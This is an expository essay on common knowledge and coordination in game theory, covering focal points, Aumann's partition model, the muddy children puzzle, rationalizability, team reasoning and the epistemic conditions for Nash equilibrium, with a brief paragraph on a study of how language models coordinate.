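# How much common knowledge coordination needs, and the paradoxes of knowing too much

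## What is common knowledge, and why would coordination need it?

In the technical sense, information is common knowledge in a group when everyone has it, everyone knows that everyone has it, and so on without end. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists study it because people who want to coordinate must form expectations about one another's expectations, and it is hard to say where these stop.

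The economist Schelling (1980) gave the standard example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed beforehand where to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and that depends on where she thinks he expects to find her. Schelling still thought their chances were good, because some meeting place may be so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. He called such a place a focal point, an option that stands out so that each player expects the others to pick it.

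In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the spouses are Liz and Robert and the store has four floors. Suppose each gets a payoff of 1 if they search the same floor and 0 otherwise. This is a coordination game, a game with at least two outcomes in which each player does best by matching what the others do. Each of the four ways of meeting is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. If Liz is on the second floor, Robert can only lose by going elsewhere, and the same holds for her if he is there. This is true of every floor, so the payoffs give them no reason to choose one over another. If both pick a floor at random, they have a one in four chance of meeting.

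Robert is rational, meaning that he chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given his beliefs. He will therefore go to the second floor if he thinks Liz is likely enough to go there. But Liz is rational too, so he has reason to think this only if he thinks she expects him there. She has reason to expect him only if she thinks he expects her. Each expectation depends on a further expectation about what the other person expects, and the payoffs don't single out a floor at any step.

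Schelling imagined solving the couple's problem with a conspicuous sign advising customers who lose each other to meet at the information booth on the ground floor. Either spouse could have thought of the booth without the sign, but with it, each can see the sign and count on the other to see it and to count on the same in return. Logicians call a fact mutual knowledge of order 1 in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is mutual knowledge of order 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and of order n if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge of order n − 1. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. Common belief is defined the same way with belief in place of knowledge, and unlike knowledge, belief can be false.

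A group can have mutual knowledge of one order without having it of the next. Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. The lateness is then mutual knowledge of order 1 and of no higher order. It becomes common knowledge once a student tells the whole class that the instructor told him so.

If it were common knowledge between Liz and Robert that both would go to the second floor, each would have a decisive reason to go there. It is less clear that they need common knowledge to meet. They might both pick the second floor by luck. The philosopher David Lewis discussed another possibility in *Convention* (1969), in which each goes to the second floor because each falsely believes that the other goes there out of mindless habit. They would meet, but both would be wrong about the other's reasoning. Lewis refused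 to call this a convention because he required the parties to have correct beliefs about one another, and the same objection applies if the false beliefs are one or two levels higher, about what the other believes. The case for common knowledge is thus strongest for people who coordinate because they understand each other, and weaker if all that matters is that they end up on the same floor.

### The partition model

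*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) replaced the endless list of "I know that you know" with a finite calculation. The model starts from a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is the true state. Each person has a partition, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells. She can tell which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell it is. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true. A person knows an event if the cell containing the true state lies entirely inside it, because the statement is then true in every state she considers possible.

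Aumann's example has four states, α, β, γ and δ. The first person's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and the second person's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. The states could stand for the four quarters of a shopping day. Robert knows only whether noon has passed, which gives him the first partition. Liz can see only whether the store's coffee bar is open, and it closes for the last quarter, which gives her the second.

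Suppose it is the first quarter, α. The event that the bar is open, E, consists of α, β and γ. Robert knows E because it is morning, and Liz knows E because she can see the bar. But Liz cannot rule out that it is the third quarter, γ. In γ Robert would know only that it was afternoon, and he could not rule out that the bar was shut. So Liz does not know that Robert knows the bar is open.

| Event | States in which it holds |
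|---|---|
| E: the bar is open | α, β, γ |
| Robert knows E | α, β |
| Liz knows E | α, β, γ |
| E is mutual knowledge of order 1 | α, β |
| Robert knows that E is mutual knowledge of order 1 | α, β |
| Liz knows that E is mutual knowledge of order 1 | none |
| E is mutual knowledge of order 2 | none |

Four states allow sixteen events. Only E and the trivial event, which contains all four states, are mutual knowledge at α, and only the trivial event is common knowledge.

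We can get this answer faster by collecting every state reachable from the true state in steps, where each step goes from one state to another that some person cannot tell apart from it. Aumann showed that an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of these states. Liz cannot tell α from γ, and Robert cannot tell γ from δ, where the bar is shut, so E is not common knowledge at α. The nearest state in which E is false is two steps away, so mutual knowledge of E fails at the second order.

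The calculation assumes that Robert and Liz know each other's partitions, know that they both know them, and so on. Aumann pointed this out himself. He thought the assumption did not make the result less general, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it.

The example also shows how coordination could depend on higher-order knowledge. Suppose Liz and Robert want to meet at the bar, but each will go only if certain that the other will. In δ, Liz sees that the bar is shut and stays away. Robert cannot tell γ from δ, so in the afternoon he cannot be certain that she will go, and he stays away in both states. When Liz sees that the bar is open, she cannot rule out that it is afternoon, so she cannot be certain that Robert will go, and she never goes. Robert can work this out, so he stays away in the morning too. They never meet, even though both know all morning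 that the bar is open.

Now suppose a loudspeaker announces that the bar is open whenever it is. At α, neither of them learns anything new about the bar. But the announcement removes Robert's uncertainty in the afternoon, and with it the last step of the path from α to δ. E therefore becomes common knowledge, and both can go.

Much of this depends on requiring certainty. If the four quarters are equally likely, as in Aumann's example, then Liz should think there is a two-thirds probability that it is morning when she sees the bar open. If odds of two to one were good enough for her, she would go without any announcement. In the morning, Robert could be sure that she would see the open bar and go, so he would go too.

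### The muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows the same effect with more people. Logicians usually tell it about children with mud on their foreheads, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it about diners at a barbecue. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark all have sauce on their faces, and each can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has cleaned up. Nobody moves at the first two rings, but all three reach for a napkin at the third.

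Each of the three faces is either clean or messy, so there are eight possible states. The announcement rules out the state in which everyone is clean, leaving seven. If only one diner were messy, that diner would see two clean faces, realise the cook meant them, and wipe their face at the first ring. Nobody does, so everyone can rule out the three states with one messy face, leaving four. If exactly two diners were messy, each would see one messy face. When that diner didn't wipe at the first ring, each would realise that their own face was messy too, and both would wipe at the second. Again nobody does, so everyone can rule out the three states with two messy faces. Only the state in which all three are messy remains, and at the third ring everyone knows it.

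The cook told the diners nothing they did not already know, since each could see two messy faces. Yet Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that without the announcement nobody would ever work out the state of their own face, however long the questioning went on. If nothing had ruled out the all-clean state, a lone messy diner who saw two clean faces would have no reason to move at the first ring. Everyone would therefore sit still at that ring whatever the state of their faces, and the diners would learn nothing from seeing no one move. They would know no more at the second ring than at the first, and the same would be true of every later ring.

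The announcement changed what the diners knew about each other's knowledge. Before the cook speaks, Cathy knows that at least one diner is messy, and she knows that Jennifer and Mark know it, since each of them can see the other's messy face. But for all Cathy knows, she is clean. If she were, Jennifer would see only one messy face, Mark's, and might think that she herself was clean. If Jennifer were clean too, Mark would see two clean faces and would not know that anyone was messy. So Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows that Mark knows that someone is messy. The all-clean state is three steps from the true one, so the fact that someone is messy is mutual knowledge of order 2 but not of order 3.

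With k messy people, the fact that someone is messy is mutual knowledge of order k − 1 before the announcement. Halpern and Moses state that order k is enough for the messy people to work out that they are messy, but order k − 1 is not. Three messy diners therefore need order 3. The announcement produces common knowledge, which is more than they need. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) make this point in *Common knowledge revisited* and contrast the puzzle with that of two generals who must attack at the same moment, where, they say, no finite order is enough.

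An announcement has this effect only if it is public. Halpern and Moses observe that in the version with children, the father would have achieved nothing by telling each child privately. Each child would have heard something it already knew and learned nothing about the others. Even the public announcement works only if it is already common knowledge that everyone takes in what the father says to the group. The diners also have to trust each other's reasoning. Cathy learns from Jennifer's stillness because she takes it to mean that Jennifer does not yet know. If she suspected Jennifer of being slow or inattentive, she could conclude nothing from it.

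### Where the idea came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of the messy-faces puzzle in 1953 and remarked that it was already well known. Schelling described the regress of expectations in 1960 but did not formally define the concept. The sociologist Morris Friedell defined it in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969 as *On the structure of shared awareness*. The paper models sentences such as "A thinks B thinks" with algebraic operators and uses them to define a "common opinion". Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" the same year, in the first full philosophical treatment, and also asked how a public event could give rise to it. He later called the term unfortunate, because nothing in his account guaranteed that what people commonly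 "knew" was true. Aumann independently arrived at his own definition in 1976, and it is the one economists mostly use. Fagin and colleagues credit Lewis with coming first, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Friedell with the first mathematical analysis.

### Bicchieri's dilemma

In *Rationality and Coordination*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (1993) asks how much knowledge agents need to coordinate successfully. She argues against the view that rational self-interest is enough to explain how separate decisions add up to an orderly result. In a review of the book, Janssen (1995) points out that finding all the Nash equilibria of a game does not show that rational players will do their part in one of them. Liz and Robert, for example, can list their four equilibria, but the list doesn't help them coordinate.

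Bicchieri found problems whichever way the question is answered. If agents need unbounded knowledge of one another, a series of paradoxes follows. One concerns backward induction, which solves a game of successive moves by settling the last move first and working back to the first. She found that this method requires players to know enough about each other's rationality, but not too much, a result Janssen singles out as remarkable.

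But if agents need only very little knowledge, it is hard to see how they could coordinate. Bicchieri (1988) had already given a reason in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*. When a game has several equilibria, various beliefs are rational, and no player can be certain which beliefs the others attribute to him.

The messy diners fall between these extremes, since order 3 is enough for them and order 2 is useless. Bicchieri's dilemma raises the question of whether coordination in general has a level of knowledge high enough for people to act together but low enough to avoid the paradoxes. She did not think that rationality and knowledge alone could settle it. In her view, agents coordinate by learning about each other, and a theory of rational choice needs models of learning as well as an evolutionary account of how spontaneous order persists.

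## What can players manage when they know only that the others are rational?

At the low end of Bicchieri's dilemma, players know the payoffs of a game and that the others are rational, but they know nothing of one another's habits, tastes or plans. Game theorists usually study the strongest version of this case, in which it is common knowledge that every player is rational, and ask which choices this rules out.

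### Dominance and rationalizability

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A rational player never chooses a dominated strategy, because no belief about the others could make it the best choice. Suppose the owners of two rival cafés must each set a high, medium or low price without knowing what the other will charge. Each cell below lists the first owner's profit, then the second owner's.

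| | Second owner: high | Second owner: medium | Second owner: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner: high | 6, 6 | 2, 8 | 0, 5 |
| First owner: medium | 8, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First owner: low | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A medium price dominates a high one. It earns the first owner 8 instead of 6 if her rival's price is high, 4 instead of 2 if it is medium, and 1 instead of 0 if it is low. The game is symmetric, so he will not charge a high price either. A low price does not dominate a medium one at first, because a medium price earns more against a high one. But if she knows that he is rational, she can ignore that case. Against his two remaining prices, a low price earns her 5 instead of 4 and 2 instead of 1. He can reason the same way, so both charge a low price and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had charged a high price.

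Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. The first round requires only that each owner is rational, and the second also requires each to know that the other is. Every further round requires one more order of mutual knowledge. If the owners had ten prices to choose from and each round eliminated one, they would need nine rounds to reach a single price, and their rationality would have to be mutual knowledge of order 8. Common knowledge of rationality is enough for any number of rounds.

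Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, worked out which strategies remain when players carry this reasoning to the end. A rationalizable strategy is one that a player can choose consistently with common knowledge of the game and of rationality. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, spell this out for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal given some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if that belief gives positive probability only to strategies the other player can justify, using beliefs that give positive probability only to strategies the first player can justify, and so on. In a two-player game, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive iterated elimination, provided we also delete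 any strategy that a random mixture of others dominates. In the café example, the low price is each owner's only rationalizable strategy.

Bernheim argued that we cannot discard any rationalizable strategy on grounds of rationality alone. Pearce pointed out that players who each pick a rationalizable strategy do not always reach a Nash equilibrium. In the café game they do, because each owner has only one strategy left, but in coordination games players can have several left and may not reach an equilibrium.

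### Why every option survives

In Liz and Robert's store, each floor is the best choice for one of them if the other goes there too, so no floor dominates another. Robert could go to the second floor because he expects Liz to go there, expects her to expect him there, and so on, while Liz goes to the third floor by the same reasoning. Both would be rational, and neither would doubt the other's rationality at any level, but they would miss each other because each was wrong about where the other was going. Common knowledge of rationality does not rule out this mistake.

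Likewise, when n options all give the same payoff for a match and nothing for a mismatch, all n are rationalizable. If nothing else distinguishes them, the couple's one in four chance becomes 1/n, because n of the n² pairs of choices match. Two people trying to name the same number from 1 to 100 would succeed, on average, once in a hundred tries.

The players would do better if people tended to favour some numbers. When a fraction p₁ of people choose the first of n options, p₂ the second and so on, two people drawn at random match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². This sum is smallest, at 1/n, when all the options are equally popular. If 60 percent of people chose the same number, the chance of a match would be at least 36 percent. A shared leaning towards some option would therefore be enough to improve the players' chances, but their rationality gives them no reason to have one.

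### The Hi-Lo game

Theorists use Hi-Lo, a game named by the economist Michael Bacharach, to test whether rational players manage better when one way of matching is plainly the best. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently.

Suppose Liz thinks that Robert will choose Lo with probability q. Her expected payoff is then q from choosing Lo and 2(1 − q) from choosing Hi, so Lo is at least as good as Hi if q ≥ 2/3. She can be that confident and still believe he is rational if she thinks that he is equally confident she will choose Lo, that he thinks she is equally confident about him, and so on. Lo is therefore rationalizable, and even common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee that the players will choose Hi.

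Looking for a Nash equilibrium does not help either, since both players choosing Lo is also an equilibrium. In another, each player chooses Lo with probability 2/3 and Hi with probability 1/3. They then match five times out of nine on average, and each expects a payoff of only 2/3, less than if both always chose Lo.

Yet Hi seems obviously right, and Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) note in *Testing team reasoning* that almost everyone chooses it in the few experiments on the game. It is difficult to explain why Hi is right. Liz has a reason to hope that Robert will choose Hi, because it is better for both of them, but she does not yet have a reason to expect it.

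John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten took the opposite view in 1988, holding that players with common knowledge of rationality should select the equilibrium that pays everyone the most, as Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) report in *You Better Play 7*. Colombo and Guala (2023) note in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs* that Harsanyi and Selten meant this principle to serve only until someone found a better one.

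The principle predicts behavior poorly when aiming for the best outcome is risky. In the weak-link game that Devetag and colleagues used, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each gets 6 plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which her own number exceeds the lower one. If both choose 7, they get 13 each. But a player who chooses 7 gets only 1 if her partner chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees her a payoff of 7. If she expects her partner to choose either 1 or 7, then 7 is the better choice only if she thinks her partner is at least 50 percent likely to choose it. In Hi-Lo, a one-third chance that the other player will choose Hi is enough.

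Devetag and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that people reach the best equilibrium in games of this kind only under very special conditions. A defender of Harsanyi and Selten could reply that the people in those experiments lacked common knowledge of rationality. The principle could then still hold for ideal players, but this reply doesn't explain why ideal players would expect one another to follow it.

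### Focal points

Schelling argued that players use features of the options that the payoffs leave out. Besides using the example of the lost couple in the store, he asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, as the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) recounts. Schelling did not think one could work out focal points from a game's structure, and he compared trying to do so to proving by formal deduction that a joke is funny.

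People might match on such questions simply because the same things come to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by giving only some of their subjects a reason to match. Subjects answered questions such as "name a year" or "name a city in England". Those asked only for the first answer that came to mind often wrote their birth year or their home town. Most of those who could earn money by giving the same answer as an anonymous partner wrote London and 1990, which was the current year. When more than half of a group gives the same answer, two members drawn at random will match more than a quarter of the time, compared with 1 percent for two people who each pick a year at random from the last hundred.

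The change in the answers matters more than the matching rate. A subject who would have written her birth year but wrote 1990 instead was looking for a year that would stand out to her partner as well as to her. If she thought her partner more likely to write 1990 than any other year, 1990 was her best answer whatever she believed about the partner's reasons, so she did not have to follow the regress of expectations any further. This is far less than common knowledge but more than knowing that the partner is rational, because she had to know something about what people like her partner notice.

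Players in these games care only about matching, but Schelling also tried questions in which they would disagree about the best way to match. In one, players A and B each named heads or tails. If both said heads, A would get $3 and B $2, and if both said tails, the reverse. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs said heads, so a random pair would have matched about 58 percent of the time. In another, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the biggest prize went to the one whose letter came first. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC. Three such players would all write ABC about 55 percent of the time, whereas three random orders would agree once in 36 tries on average. Schelling concluded that the need to agree outweighed the conflict of interest, though his only evidence was informal surveys.

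Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a tiny conflict of interest could undo the effect. For one game, they asked people to imagine that they were playing with a University of Chicago student and had to choose between two of the city's skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the much less known AT&T Building. People often coordinated on the option with the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but often failed to when the payoffs differed even slightly between the players. In the most extreme cases, a difference of about 2 percent brought matching below the rate expected from random choice.

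A difference that small hardly changes a player's best choice, given what she expects the other player to do. Suppose meeting at the tower pays Robert 1.00 and meeting at the other building pays him 1.02. He should go to the tower if he thinks Liz is more than 50.5 percent likely to go there, compared with 50 percent if the payoffs were equal. The asymmetry must have hurt coordination mainly by changing what players expected of each other. Two players do worse than chance only if they lean in opposite directions, for example if each leans towards the building that pays that player more. Crawford and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning, in which each player takes only k steps of reasoning about the others, could explain the failures.

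Focal points can still influence players whose interests conflict. In a 2014 experiment that the American Economic Association describes, Andrea Isoni and colleagues gave pairs of players 90 seconds to divide up disks that stood for sums of money. If both were still claiming the same disk at the end, neither got anything. The disks' positions had no bearing on the rules, but in one layout that favoured the left-hand player, that player earned an average of 10 percent more than the right-hand player over 72 matches. Unlike Crawford's players, these players could see each other's claims and adjust their own. Even so, the results were mixed, and many pairs held out over the most valuable disk until the last moment.

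In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the focal answers depended more on culture. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. One model often gave an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their matching rate to the human level or above. This fits Schelling's view that players find focal points by drawing on a shared background, which further deduction cannot replace.

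### Team reasoning

Calling Hi a focal point because it has the highest payoff would explain why people choose it, but not why it is the rational choice. Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that players in such games ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". A player who reasons this way looks for the pair of choices that is best for the group and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo that pair is Hi and Hi, which she can see without first predicting the other player's choice.

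Hi-Lo is a poor test of the theory, because level-k reasoning also leads to Hi. A player who thinks the other will choose at random expects 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo, so she chooses Hi. A player who expects the other to reason like that will also choose Hi. Experimenters therefore use a game that Schelling described, in which the two explanations predict different choices. In Thom and colleagues' version, each player sees four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9, and the players earn the number on a card only if both choose the same card. Each card has a distinct pattern on the back, but the players cannot see it, and the computer shuffles the cards separately for each player, so they cannot tell the three 10s apart.

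If both players pick a 10, they have a one in three chance of picking the same card, so each can expect about 3.3. If both pick the 9, each gets 9. Team reasoners should therefore pick the 9. But a player who thinks the other will pick at random expects 2.5 from any of the 10s and 2.25 from the 9, so she picks a 10. A player who expects her partner to pick a 10 will also pick a 10.

Thom and colleagues report that in experiments with such games, people's choices fit only team reasoning in some games and only level-k reasoning in others, sometimes within the same experiment. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) found more team reasoning when the option that was best for the team also gave the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives did, and less when matching on some other option would have paid both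 players more. The card game has this second feature, since two players who match on the 9 would both have earned more by matching on a 10.

Choosing the 9 also does not prove team reasoning, since a player might choose it only because it is the odd one out. A game with five 10s and a single 1 would distinguish the two motives. Two players who each pick a 10 can expect 2, but two who pick the 1 get only 1. A team reasoner who works out expected payoffs should therefore take a 10, while someone who just looks for the odd one out takes the 1.

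Thom and colleagues tested the theory more directly by asking whether people who feel closer to their partners do more team reasoning. In their first experiment, half of the 632 online participants counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, shared a nationality and a political preference with their partner, and entered a lottery that both would win or lose together. None of this made them feel significantly closer to their partner or choose more like a team. Across all participants, those who felt closer made more of the choices that team reasoning predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in those choices.

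In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played 20 rounds, either with the friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but they made the team choice about equally often, 10.0 times against 9.6. Friends agreed on 4.6 cards on average and strangers on 5.2, a difference small enough to be chance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers classed 46.4 percent of the strangers as team reasoners but only 20.6 percent of the friends. They suggest that friends tried to use what they knew of each other to predict each other's choices. If so, the extra knowledge did not help them coordinate, perhaps because each was trying to adapt to a partner who was also adapting.

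Even if people do reason as a team, rationality may not require it. The problem was to explain what Liz should do given her own preferences and beliefs, but team reasoning is a way to work out what she and Robert should do as a pair. Colman, Pulford and Rose state in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* that it requires collective preferences and a distinctive way of reasoning from them. The standard definition of rationality doesn't require Liz to adopt either, and Colombo and Guala hold that people cannot rationally choose whether to act as individuals or as a group.

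A supporter of team reasoning can answer that in Hi-Lo the pair's interest is also Liz's own, so she gives nothing up by asking what they should do together. This is true if Robert asks the same question. But if he instead chooses Lo because he expects Lo from her, she will get nothing by choosing Hi, her part in the best plan. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other is reasoning as a member of the team. The regress of expectations then starts again, this time over which question each of them is asking.

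Colombo and Guala try to stop the regress with what they call "belief-less reasoning". A player works out which outcome is best for both and does her part in it, ignoring what the other believes. In Hi-Lo, both players then choose Hi, and they need even less knowledge of each other than common knowledge of rationality requires. But Liz would have to choose Hi even if she had good evidence that Robert was about to choose Lo. The method also works only when a single outcome is best for both players. In Liz and Robert's store, four outcomes are equally good, so they would still need something like Schelling's sign to know which floor to search.

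## How much must players know to reach an equilibrium?

Liz and Robert can miss each other even with common knowledge of rationality, because each can be wrong about where the other is going. In a Nash equilibrium nobody makes this mistake, so players need some knowledge of what the others will do to reach one by reasoning. Economists long supposed players need common knowledge. Koessler (2000), in *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors*, quotes a 1989 article by Ribeiro and Werlang, who thought the players' actions had to be common knowledge before anyone took them. Aumann had written in 1987 that common knowledge "underlies all of game theory".

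He withdrew that remark after he and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players have to know. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved three results, two of which do not involve common knowledge.

### When players know each other's choices

The first result follows almost directly from the definitions. If each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player makes a best reply to the others' choices. If Robert knows that Liz is going to the second floor, and she knows that he is, both will go there. Robert doesn't have to know that Liz knows where he is going, so mutual knowledge of order 1 is enough.

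The players don't even have to know that the others are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game that has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo. Both players choose Lo, and each is certain that the other will. But one of them thinks there is an even chance that her partner considers her equally likely to choose Hi or Lo. If he does, he would do better with Hi, so choosing Lo would be irrational. She therefore thinks there is an even chance that he is irrational. This doesn't affect her choice, because she is sure that he will choose Lo either way.

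### Two players who are unsure of each other

Players are usually less certain than this. A player's conjecture is the probabilities she gives to what the other players will do. With two players, we can treat Liz's conjecture about Robert as his strategy and Robert's conjecture about Liz as hers, and ask whether the two strategies form an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger gave a short proof that they do if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures are all mutual knowledge of order 1. Knowing something here means giving it probability 1.

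1. Take any choice that Liz thinks Robert might make, meaning one to which her conjecture gives a positive probability.
2. Liz is certain of Robert's payoffs, of his conjecture about her and of his rationality. She must therefore think it possible that he makes this choice while having those payoffs and that conjecture, and while being rational.
3. A rational player makes only choices that are best replies to his conjecture. The choice is therefore a best reply to Robert's conjecture about Liz.
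4. The same is true of every other choice Liz thinks Robert might make and, with the roles reversed, of every choice he thinks she might make. Each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which is what it takes for the two to be a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Liz and Robert are playing Hi-Lo. Each thinks the other is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo, and each knows the other thinks so. Liz can work out that Robert expects a higher payoff from Hi. If she knows he is rational, she should be certain he will choose Hi, which contradicts her conjecture that he is equally likely to choose either. Only conjectures that match one of Hi-Lo's three equilibria avoid such a contradiction.

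Here, unlike in the first result, the players must know that the others are rational. Suppose Robert is certain that Liz will choose Hi, and she knows this but thinks he may well pick at random. Both might be rational and know each other's conjectures. Yet she gives some probability to his choosing Lo, which is not a best reply to Hi, so the conjectures are not an equilibrium.

The theorem is about the players' conjectures, not their actions. If Liz and Robert each think the other is equally likely to be on any of the store's four floors, every floor is a best reply and their conjectures form an equilibrium. They can satisfy all the theorem's conditions and still have no idea where to find each other. To be sure of meeting, they need to be sure of each other's choices, as in the first result.

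### Three players

Adding a third player creates two new problems. The first two may disagree about what the third will do, leaving it unclear whose conjecture should count as the third player's strategy. A player may also think that the other two players' choices are correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently.

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players therefore has stronger conditions. The payoffs and the players' rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Under these conditions, each player's opponents all share the same conjecture about that player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

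| Players | Payoffs | Rationality | Choices or conjectures | What forms an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Each knows her own | Each is rational | Mutual knowledge of choices | The choices |
| Two | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge of conjectures | The conjectures |
| Three or more, with a common prior | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge | Common knowledge of conjectures | The conjectures |

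One of their examples shows why mutual knowledge of the conjectures is no longer enough. Rowena and Colin each lay down a penny, heads or tails up. Rowena gets 1 if the pennies match, and Colin gets 1 if they differ. At the same time, Matt either takes a sure payoff of 2 or bets that the pennies will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing otherwise. In the game's only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads with probability 1/2. The pennies then match half the time, so a bet pays 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

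Now suppose there are three possible situations. Rowena and Colin know which one they are in. Matt doesn't, but he gets one of four tips about whether the pennies will match. The table shows the probabilities all three players start from and the tip Matt gets in each case. Heads and tails are equally likely in every case.

| | Pennies match | Pennies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 18/52, tip B | 18/52, tip A |
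| Situation 2 | 6/52, tip C | 6/52, tip B |
| Situation 3 | 2/52, tip D | 2/52, tip C |

Suppose they are in situation 2 and the pennies will match. Matt gets tip C, which he would also get in situation 3 if the pennies were going to differ. The first case is three times as likely as the second, so he thinks a match is 75 percent likely. A bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he bets.

In situation 2, Rowena and Colin know that Matt has tip B or tip C. Tip B, like tip C, makes a match 75 percent likely, by 18 to 6, so they know his conjecture and that he will bet. Matt knows their conjectures too, because in both situations he considers possible, Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails and are certain that he will bet.

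The conjectures are therefore mutual knowledge. Everyone is rational in every case in the table, so rationality is common knowledge. The players even agree about one another, since all expect Matt to bet and think Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. But Matt doesn't bet in the only equilibrium. He bets here because his tip leads him to think the two pennies are connected.

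The mutual knowledge in this example stops at order 1. For all Rowena knows, the pennies will differ and Matt has tip B. In that case, he thinks they might be in situation 1, where she isn't certain he will bet. So she doesn't know that he knows her conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that adding more situations to the table raises the order of mutual knowledge as high as one likes, and the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium. No finite order is enough here, whereas the messy diners needed only as many orders as there were messy faces.

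Common knowledge of the conjectures solves the problem by making the choices independent. Rowena's conjecture about the other two must then be the same whether she chooses heads or tails so, with a common prior, her choice carries no information about theirs. The same is true of Colin and Matt, so Matt can no longer think that the pennies are connected.

Without a common prior, even common knowledge of the conjectures is not enough. Matt might start out more inclined than the others to expect a match. All three could have common knowledge of this difference, and he would still bet.

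Theorists have looked for weaker conditions. Aumann and Brandenburger noted that mutual knowledge of the conjectures is enough if we assume that the players agree about one another and treat the others' choices as independent. They considered the independence assumption dubious. Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, showed that only some pairs of players need to meet the conditions.

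### Polak's qualification

The conditions for three or more players do not include common knowledge of rationality, but they often imply it. In the working paper *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (1997), Polak proved that they imply it whenever the payoffs are common knowledge, a result he published in 1999.

The reason lies in the two-player proof. If the players know that Colin is rational, then every choice they think he might make is a best reply to his conjecture. When the payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge, this fact is too, because it follows from them. It is also common knowledge that the others are certain he will make one of these choices. His rationality is therefore common knowledge, although the theorem assumed only that it was mutual knowledge.

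Game theorists usually assume that the payoffs are common knowledge. In those games, three or more players who meet the theorem's conditions again face the high end of Bicchieri's dilemma. Two players can avoid it, because their conjectures need only be mutual knowledge. Liz can know that Robert is rational and what he expects of her, while suspecting that he doubts her rationality.

### Where would players get this knowledge?

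These theorems identify states of knowledge that guarantee an equilibrium, but they leave open how players could reach such a state. Robert's problem in the store was that he didn't know where Liz was going, and it doesn't help him to learn that he would make the right choice if he knew.

Aumann and Brandenburger accept that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and Koessler calls it extremely strong. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how a player could know another's conjecture, though they say they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what they are, so she knows what he expects of her. He probably doesn't know that she knows, so the knowledge is only mutual. The example works because the salesman has watched many earlier customers, so the knowledge comes from experience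 rather than from reasoning about what a rational buyer would do.

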